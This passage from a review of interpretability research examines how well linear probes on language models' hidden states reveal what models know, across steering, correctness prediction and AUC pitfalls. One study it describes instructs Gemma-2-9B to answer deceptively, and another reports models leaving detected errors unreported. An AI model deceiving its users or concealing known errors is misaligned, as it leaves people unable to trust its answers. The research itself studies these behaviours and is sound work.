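*Structured but Silent* acknowledges the problem, and its baselines suggest how large it is. The researchers trained ordinary text classifiers on the same 1,600 requests, with no access to the language models' hidden states. The best classifier, which used short sequences of words and letters, got all three labels right 86.0% of the time. This is 18 points better than Llama's answers and only 8 points worse than the probe. Training on labelled examples could therefore account by itself for most of the 26-point gap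 between the probe and Llama's answers.

The hidden states still held information that was not obvious from the wording. On 220 requests with misleading phrases, probes for the four models scored 58–62%, compared with 36–39% for the text classifiers. One request says that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables, then asks how many cables it lists. The title suggests that current stock levels need to be checked, but the request already contains the answer. The paper gives no prompted results for these requests, so they don't help measure the readout gap.

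In the geometry experiment, the correct label may depend on a convention that the prompt did not explain. Two lines can be parallel without a recorded Parallel relation, for instance because the designer fixed each one as horizontal, and the correct label is then NoConstraint. Qwen2.5-7B recognised 80% of the pairs labelled Parallel but less than 1% of those labelled NoConstraint, which would make sense if it was describing how the shapes looked. A trained probe can learn what the designers tended to record. It also receives the hidden states of the right two shapes, while the model has to find those shapes itself.

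A probe with enough training may even compute the answer from the input. Gradient-boosted trees, a non-linear method that used only the numbers in the drawings, scored 0.697 on the geometry task, about the same as the probes. Linear probes on versions of the models with random weights scored 0.475–0.546, a margin over chance roughly two-thirds as large as with the trained models. The higher scores with the trained models show that pretraining made the relations easier to extract, but not that a model had identified a particular pair as, say, tangent.

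Sun and colleagues tested this rival explanation. They gave Gemma 2 2B sums of two three-digit numbers and took the hidden state at the equals sign, just before the answer. The first digit of the answer can depend on a carry. For 652 + 185, it is 8 rather than 7 because 52 + 85 is more than 99. Probes on the last layers predicted the correct first digit more than 90% of the time, even though the researchers had selected the sums so that the model got half of them wrong.

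If the probes were doing the addition, they should predict the sum accurately at any layer where the two numbers are available. At layer 5, small neural networks recovered each digit of the two numbers 88% to 100% of the time, but probes predicted the sum accurately only in much deeper layers. This suggests the probes relied on computation the model had already done.

The test doesn't rule out a combination of the two explanations. There were only 560 training sums, and recovering single digits is easier than learning to add them with a carry. A later layer might contain a partial sum and a separate signal for the carry, which a probe could learn to combine even when the model fails to. Sun and colleagues prefer the cautious view that the probes refine "partial, noisy information" about the result, which would mean that a probe can be right about a sum the model never finished.

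### Acting on what a probe finds

One way to go beyond such comparisons is to change the hidden state and see whether the output improves. Steering does this by adding a vector while the model runs:

h_new = h + αv

The vector v usually points from the average hidden state for one label to the average for another, and α sets the strength.

The earlier two-entry example shows that steering can leave the text unchanged even when the model uses the information. The first entry, r, is 1 for quadratic code and −1 for linear code, and the output head scores "one" as 2s − 0.5r and "repeated" as −2s + 0.5r. Steering the hidden state for linear code, (−1, 1), along r with α = 4 changes it to (3, 1), which gives scores of 0.5 for "one" and −0.5 for "repeated". The probability of "one" falls from 0.99 to 0.73, but a model that picks the most probable word still writes "one". With α = 6, the hidden state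 is (5, 1) and the model writes "repeated". A researcher who stopped at α = 4 would see no change in the text and might wrongly conclude that the head doesn't use r.

Increasing α does not always solve the problem. In the example, the two kinds of program differ by 2 along r, so α = 6 moves the hidden state three times that distance. In a real model, a change that large may disturb other computations. Steering can also fail because it happens after attention has carried the information to other tokens, or because it changes one copy of a fact while the model relies on another.

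Some of these problems may affect Liang and colleagues' results. They tried to change NoConstraint answers to Parallel by steering the hidden states of both shapes. Even at the highest strength, this produced Parallel in at most 7.0% of cases, compared with up to 8.2% for random vectors. Steering Llama-3.1-8B at an early layer changed 88% of its answers, but rarely to the intended label. Steering Qwen2.5-3B at the layer with the best probe changed only 1% of its answers, perhaps because the necessary information from the shapes had already reached the answer position. The patching results also don't show whether the model uses the relation, because the study measured the effect of patching on the probe's prediction, not on the model's answer.

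Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tried to correct Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers to medical exam questions. The model reasoned through each question ten times. If at least six of the answers were right, Liu labelled the long wrong ones "overthinking", a term meant to describe the pattern, not explain it. A probe separated these errors from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, only a little better than the 66.7% from always guessing the more common type. Averaged over the two types, its accuracy was 62.3%, compared with 50% for guessing.

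Liu then steered the model away from overthinking and towards the average hidden state for correct answers. None of the 29 configurations, which varied the vectors, layers and strengths, reliably improved accuracy on 1,273 test questions. The main version changed accuracy by −0.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.8 to 2.4. Steering still changed 38% to 56% of answers in the three conditions Liu examined in detail. As a check on the method, Liu also successfully steered the model with a vector for refusing requests.

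The failure is less surprising given that the probe decoded a type of error, not the correct option. A fixed vector is the same for every question, so it can't indicate whether the answer is A or C. The signal also developed late. A probe at the end of the question scored 54.4%, against a chance rate of 50%, while the 71.6% came from a probe at the end of the response, after the model had given its answer.

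Despite the failure, this direction seems to overlap with something the model needs to answer correctly. When Liu removed it from the hidden states, accuracy fell by 3.6 points, while removing random directions raised accuracy by 0.3 points on average. A small neural network that learned to adjust each hidden state individually did improve accuracy by 2.8 points, correcting 140 answers but making 104 wrong. The p-value was 0.025, but Liu tested many interventions, so this result needs replication.

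Zheng and colleagues had more success with a method that also adapts to each input. Using labelled transcripts, they found the attention heads (the separate units within an attention layer) whose attention most often fell on the failing step. On a new transcript, they chose a step by a vote among up to five of these heads, then used other heads to push the model's answer toward that step's number. This identified the failing step more accurately than the best prompting method for all seven models on both sets of transcripts. Qwen 7B's accuracy, for example, rose from 14.3% to 30.2% on the short transcripts. However, accuracy in identifying the responsible agent fell in 3 of the 14 comparisons.

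These gains show that the models contained useful information about the failing step. They are weaker evidence that the models normally use it, because the vote is a trained readout and the intervention makes the model output the result.

### Parts of a probe that affect the answer

A probe may combine information that affects the model's output with information that does not. To separate the two, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke a probe's direction into smaller parts in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They told Gemma-2-9B to answer deceptively when labeling factual statements True or False, and the probe was designed to tell true statements from false ones.

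The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates a hidden state as a sum of features:

h ≈ Σ f_i d_i

Each feature i has a fixed direction d_i, and f_i is how active the feature is on the current input. Only a few of the 16,384 features are active at a time. If the probe has weights w, its score is approximately the sum of f_i (w·d_i), so the size of w·d_i shows how much weight the probe gives to feature i. Each feature also has an estimated effect on the difference between the model's scores for True and False. Of the 100 features with the most weight in the probe, 12 were also among the 100 with the largest estimated effects, compared with 0.6 expected by chance.

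Next they removed features from the hidden state and counted how many answers changed. Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% to 27% of answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed about 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The contrast was smaller when they chose the features on half of the data and removed them on the other half. In that test, 12.2% of answers changed for features high on both lists, 8.5% for features high only for the probe, and 1.0% for random features.

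The features on both lists were bound to have a larger effect on the answers, since the researchers had chosen them partly for that influence. The more informative result is that removing the other probe features changed fewer answers, even though it shifted the probe's score by 24%, compared with 5% for the features on both lists. A probe's score can therefore change substantially while the model's output stays the same.

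The changes did not make the answers more truthful. In a test on 800 statements, removing the features on both lists changed 86 answers from True to False and only 4 from False to True.

The probe was still a useful guide to what the model relies on, once combined with how active each feature was. A feature can have a large weight in the probe but contribute little because it is rarely active. Tiwari and colleagues removed the 16 features that contributed most to the probe's score on actual inputs, which changed 17.6% of answers. Removing the 16 features with the largest weights changed only 6.1%.

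### From labels to explanations

Most of these experiments score a label, a digit or a single word. The models in the medical experiment wrote out their reasoning, but Liu scored only the option they chose. A gap found on such outputs may not appear in explanations, because a model that writes an explanation also chooses which facts to mention. It might name a relation correctly when asked but leave it out of an explanation, or give the right label and then describe something else, as in the selection-sort case.

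A model might also fail to name a property but still act on it. For example, it might wrongly say that a request needs no outside information, yet still search for that information when it has a search tool. *Structured but Silent* did not test whether its models chose the right tools.

How much a model can write before it answers may matter too. In the geometry and recall tasks, the models had to answer with their next token. Room to work before answering helped the reasoning models on Zhang and colleagues' puzzles. Writing an explanation provides some of that room, so a model might state a fact after a few sentences that it can't state immediately. But an early mistake in the explanation could also lead to later ones.

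Researchers could test explanations directly by having an unmodified model explain a set of programs, then asking it separately for each program's running time. They could also apply a probe to the model's hidden states from the same explanations and check every statement the explanations make about running time. If the model gave the right running time when asked but the wrong one in its explanation, the problem would lie in how it writes explanations. If only the probe was right, the model might have failed to use the information, or the probe might have computed the running time from other facts about the code.

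## Predicting from hidden states whether an output will be correct

The probes discussed so far recovered facts such as a program's running time or the relation between two shapes. Researchers can also train a probe to predict whether a model's output will be correct. For code, they test each generated program, label it pass or fail, and train the probe to predict that label from a hidden state.

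If a probe trained to predict correctness from hidden states works on new examples, then hidden states predict output quality. But this doesn't show that decodable facts about a task lead to good text. If a model usually fails at problems about road networks, a probe can predict the failures by detecting that a problem mentions roads, even if the hidden state contains nothing about the solution.

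### What an AUC measures

Most of these studies report an AUC, which here is the chance that a correct output scores higher than an incorrect one. Suppose a probe gives scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to three programs that pass their tests, and 0.6 and 0.2 to two that fail. The passing program scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a passing and a failing program (all except 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A tied pair counts as half.

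The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If the probe scored all five programs above 0.9 in the same order, the AUC would still be 0.83, but someone who rejected programs scoring below 0.5 would accept all five.

A probe can also have a high AUC without distinguishing between two answers to the same question. If a model gets 90 of 100 easy questions right and 20 of 100 hard ones, there are 110 × 90 = 9,900 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. A probe that gives every easy question 0.8 and every hard one 0.3 scores the right answer higher in 7,200 pairs and ties in 2,500. Ties count as half, so its AUC is (7,200 + 1,250) / 9,900, or 0.85, even though it detects only whether a question is easy.

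### Whether code will pass its tests

Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, tested Qwen3-4B on 444 programming tasks from LiveCodeBench. The model's first attempt passed the unit tests on 178 of them, or 40.1%. A linear probe predicted these results from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Its AUC averaged 0.881 over 50 random train-test splits.

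Longer prompts tend to describe harder tasks, and prompt length alone gave an AUC of 0.657. To remove its influence, Di Cicco fitted a straight line that predicted each entry of the hidden state from the prompt's length, then subtracted the prediction:

h_j' = h_j − (a_j + b_j × length)

A probe on what remained had an AUC of 0.842, so prompt length explains little of the result.

Information about difficulty is also available from other sources, though. LiveCodeBench labels its tasks easy, medium or hard, and Di Cicco didn't test how well those labels, or the words of the prompt, would predict success. In the invented example above, knowing only whether a question was easy gave an AUC of 0.85.

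The labels may also partly reflect the length of the required program, because Di Cicco limited each attempt to 1,024 tokens. A model that reaches the limit before finishing will fail the tests even if its approach was right. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) found that such limits can greatly affect measured accuracy. On school mathematics problems, 60.6% of answers counted as correct with a limit of 224 tokens. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that the scoring program could read were correct.

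In earlier work, *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025) controlled better for difficulty by comparing the hidden states of correct and incorrect programs for the same task. In four models, the direction they found ranked programs better than the model's token probabilities or stated confidence did. However, they took the hidden states after the code was complete, so their result concerns checking code rather than predicting success in advance.

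### Success before longer reasoning

In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) also used hidden states at the end of the prompt, to predict whether a model would succeed on mathematics and programming problems. One of their models, GPT-OSS-20B, has low, medium and high settings for how much it reasons before answering. They collected five answers to each mathematics problem and counted the model as successful if the most frequent answer was right.

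Averaged over three problem sets, the probe's AUC fell from 0.78 at the low setting to 0.64 at the high one. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning makes success harder to predict from the prompt, but the results for the individual sets support this less clearly. The table also includes AMC, a competition for school students, which the average excludes.

| Reasoning setting | MATH | GSM8K | AIME 2025 | Average of the three | AMC |
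|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.848 | 0.767 | 0.731 | 0.78 | 0.793 |
| Medium | 0.842 | 0.660 | 0.600 | 0.70 | 0.735 |
| High | 0.855 | 0.680 | 0.375 | 0.64 | 0.691 |

About four-fifths of the fall in the average comes from AIME 2025, a harder competition with only 30 problems. At the high setting the model got 28 of them right, so the AUC depends on how the probe scored the two failures. An AUC of 0.375 means that the probe ranked 21 of the 56 success-failure pairs correctly. On MATH, which had 5,000 test problems, the AUC did not fall.

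At the high setting, a small neural network had a lower AUC than the linear probe on both MATH (0.823) and GSM8K (0.610). Its advantage in average AUC (0.76) came entirely from the same two AIME failures, so it does not show that the network recovered the lost information.

AMC gives better evidence of a real decline because it had 2,975 test problems. As the model's success rate rose from 60.3% to 83.7%, the probe's AUC fell from 0.793 to 0.691. This makes sense if the outcome increasingly depends on steps the model has not yet taken when the probe is applied. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that probes for the right answer were much more informative after the reasoning than before it.

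Lugoloobi and colleagues also trained a classifier on the words of each problem, using TF-IDF, which gives more weight to words that are frequent in one prompt but rare in others. On MATH with GPT-OSS-20B, this classifier had an AUC of 0.77 to 0.78, and the probe had about 0.85. The gap was smaller on programming problems. For a three-billion-parameter coding model, the AUC for predicting success on at least one of five attempts was 0.86 from the words and 0.91 from the hidden state. These problems came from LiveCodeBench, so word counts might also explain much of Di Cicco's result, although the models and the definition of success differed.

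The hidden states contained information beyond how difficult people find a question. For AMC, difficulty scores based on students' results were available, and the probe predicted GPT-OSS-20B's success better than those scores did at every reasoning setting. Difficulty for the model therefore differs from difficulty for people, but both are properties of the question.

Such a probe can still be useful for choosing which model should answer a problem, whether it detects the problem's difficulty or something about the solution. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a probe for each of five model configurations and sent each MATH problem to the configuration with the best balance of predicted success and cost. This matched the 92% accuracy of the most expensive configuration at about 30% of its cost.

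### Error probes and the model's own confidence

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) tested whether hidden states reveal errors that a model doesn't report. They gave models multi-step arithmetic problems and sometimes replaced an earlier step's answer with a wrong one, for instance by using 3 + 3 instead of 3 × 3. A linear probe learned to tell altered problems from unaltered ones.

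The probe's AUC was above 0.98 for all five model variants. It also detected kinds of error missing from its training data, with an AUC of at least 0.916 for each. But when Goel and colleagues used the same probe to predict whether an inserted error had turned a right final answer into a wrong one, its AUC was between 0.47 and 0.53, no better than chance.

The models' stated confidence was no more useful. Almost all the scores they produced when prompted were extreme, and Goel and colleagues could not distinguish the error rates of high-confidence and low-confidence answers. The models' output also almost never included wording that indicated doubt. So the probe detected errors that the output didn't mention, but neither the probe nor the stated confidence predicted failure.

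Nobody trained a probe to predict failure, so the hidden states could still contain information about it. The existing probe learned to give all altered problems high scores, which left little variation for identifying the ones the model would get wrong. The errors also could have caused only a few failures, because accuracy on unaltered problems was just 23% to 31%. For Qwen3-4B without extended reasoning, accuracy fell from 29.1% to 27.9% when the errors were present. These percentages fit a set of 86 problems, in which at most 25 answers could have gone from right to wrong.

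Replacing the wrong earlier step with a newly generated one cut the share of altered problems in which the probe detected an error from nearly all to 32–39%, but did not make the answers more accurate. The lack of improvement is less surprising given that the models failed most problems even without an inserted error.

A model's probabilities can provide a finer measure of confidence than a score it states. In two Llama models, the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens predicted failure with AUCs of 0.585 and 0.621, slightly better than the probe's 0.49 and 0.53. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compares its probe with three other measures of this kind. It uses the average uncertainty over the generated tokens, the share of repeated answers that agree, and a measure called P(True), which comes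 from asking the model a yes-or-no question about correctness:

P(True) = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No))

This preserves differences that a one-word reply would hide. A model may reply "Yes" twice, once with P(True) at 0.99 and once at 0.55.

### When the visible answer predicts as well

A probe on hidden states from a finished answer may only recover what anyone could see in the text. To test this, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, had small models write the conclusion that follows from a set of logical premises. They compared hidden-state probes with a classifier that used ten simple features of the conclusion's length, format and completeness.

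They also labelled the conclusions in two ways. One method counted a conclusion as correct if it shared enough keywords with the right one. In the other, two large language models judged each conclusion separately and agreed on 99% to 100% of them. The table shows the classifiers' transfer AUCs using strict and lenient versions of the judges' labels.

| Labels | Ten features of the conclusion | Hidden-state probe |
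|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 0.870 | 0.856 |
| Judges, strict (4-billion-parameter model) | 0.947 | 0.818 |
| Judges, lenient (4-billion-parameter model) | 0.970 | 0.837 |

The visible features did slightly better than the hidden states with keyword labels and much better with the judges' labels. Adding the hidden states to the visible features gave no improvement. This is because these models usually failed by writing fragments or half a conclusion, so length and completeness revealed most of the errors.

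Hidden states from before the model started to write predicted success no better. In transfer tests, four measures of the problem's difficulty, including premise count and prompt length, predicted success better than any of the probes.

These comparisons make an AUC of 0.82 or 0.84 less impressive. Villuri and colleagues point out that the hidden states may still contain useful information about correctness, but an experiment like this can't show it when the visible answer predicts correctness at least as well.

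### How crude labels create a signal

Keyword labels caused a separate problem. The keyword method labeled 15.7% of conclusions correct, but the share was 5.5% under the judges' strict labels. If both figures cover the same conclusions, at least 65% of those the keyword method accepted were wrong by the stricter standard.

An invented example shows why a probe can still predict such labels well. Suppose half of a model's conclusions are long and half are short, and length is unrelated to whether they are true. Long conclusions contain the required keywords 80% of the time because they have more words, while short ones contain them 20% of the time. A probe that detects only length then has an AUC of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.80 for predicting the keyword labels, but 0.5 for predicting whether the conclusions are true.

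Testing the probe on a new subject would not reveal the problem, because long conclusions would contain more keywords in that subject too. Villuri and colleagues found that the false signal persisted in such transfer tests.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found the same weakness in methods for detecting false answers to factual questions. Many studies label answers with ROUGE, a measure of word overlap. Many detectors did worse when tested against labels from a language-model judge, which agreed with people much better than ROUGE did. For Mistral-7B on one set of questions, the AUC of Eigenscore, a method that analyses hidden states, fell from 0.873 to 0.669. Simple measures of answer length often did as well as the complex detectors.

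### Where probes did better than the answer

Villuri and colleagues then designed a task in which the form of the answer could reveal nothing. They showed a model some premises and a conclusion and asked it to answer only YES or NO to whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half had a single change that made them invalid.

Qwen3-0.6B answered YES every time, so it was right exactly when the conclusion was valid, and a probe for validity also predicted whether the model would be right. The probe had an AUC of 0.964 on forms of proof absent from its training data, compared with 0.759 for word overlap between the premises and the conclusion.

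Most of this information had also reached the output head. Villuri and colleagues found that the difference between the model's scores for YES and NO ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUC of 0.887. The model answered YES every time because the difference was positive even for invalid conclusions. On average, the difference was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, the threshold for answering YES. Moving that threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without using the hidden states. Giving the model four solved examples had almost the same effect.

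| Qwen3 model | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers (%) | 50.0 | 93.2 | 84.8 |
| AUC of the difference between YES and NO scores | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy after moving the threshold (%) | 81.0 | 92.7 | 94.2 |

The probe did better than the score difference in all three models, but its advantage shrank from 0.076 to about 0.01. It still gave the right verdict on 63.4% of the 82 conclusions that the 4B model misjudged. The 8B model's lower accuracy had a different cause, since 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO.

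A probe can partly succeed at this task without using the premises, because some altered conclusions are implausible on their own. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe for Qwen3-0.6B still had an AUC of 0.817. The premises mattered much more when the altered conclusion had the same words as the original in different roles, with an AUC of 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them.

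In another test, an ant followed a list of moves on a grid, and the model had to judge whether a stated final position was correct. The answer could not be inferred from the position alone. For lists of two or three moves, the probe for Qwen3-0.6B had an AUC of 0.704, compared with 0.587 for the difference between the YES and NO scores. For four to six moves, both were close to chance, so in this experiment the probe had a clear advantage only when the model could do part of the task.

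### Difficulty, length, labels and transfer

A convincing study of correctness probes would compare them with predictions based on the prompt's difficulty and the answer's length and format. It would also use labels that measure correctness rather than wording, and test the probes on new kinds of task. The studies by Di Cicco, Lugoloobi and colleagues, and Goel and colleagues each meet only some of these conditions.

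| Control | Di Cicco | Lugoloobi and colleagues | Goel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt difficulty | Prompt length only | Length and words, plus human difficulty scores for AMC | Matched problems with and without an error |
| Answer length and format | No, and a short limit may affect the labels | No separate test | Token probabilities, but not length or format |
| Label quality | Unit tests | Known answers and unit tests | Exact calculated answers |
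| Transfer | New tasks from the same benchmark | Between sets of mathematics problems, with mixed results | To new kinds of inserted error, but not to failure prediction |

All three avoid keyword labels, which is their main strength. In Lugoloobi and colleagues' study, transfer was weakest for GPT-OSS-20B. At the medium setting, a probe trained on GSM8K had an AUC of 0.540 on MATH, compared with 0.850 for one trained on MATH. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the AUCs were 0.794 and 0.846. Lugoloobi and colleagues did not test transfer from mathematics to code.

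How much hidden states improve on predictions from the prompt alone also depends on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compared hidden-state probes with the best of four classifiers that used only features of the question. For Qwen3-1.7B on Kazei's own set of factual questions, the probe was at most 3 percentage points more accurate at predicting correct answers, which is within the variation between test samples. For Llama 3.2 3B on two other sets, it was 21 to 25 points more accurate. When tested on a different set of questions, Llama's probes kept about 81% of their advantage over always guessing the most common label. Qwen3-1.7B judged correctness for both models, so some labels may be wrong, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

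The most direct way to control for question difficulty is to compare a right and a wrong answer to the same question. Kirin did this on logic problems, with a model that passes each token through its layers four times. It used only the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated an answer. Across 1,164 questions, a probe on the hidden states had an AUC of 0.683, about the same as the 0.681 of a baseline that combined token probabilities with features of the question. In 73 pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe scored the right answer higher 74% of the time, compared with 52% for the baseline.

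The hidden states therefore contained information about success beyond the difficulty of the question. But a TF-IDF classifier given the same question and 48 tokens chose the right answer in 75% of the pairs, so the text contained such information too. Both classifiers seem to have relied on timing. In most pairs the wrong answer came sooner than the right one, and the probe did little better than chance in the others. A similar test on GSM8K was inconclusive, with the probe favouring the right answer in 53% of pairs.
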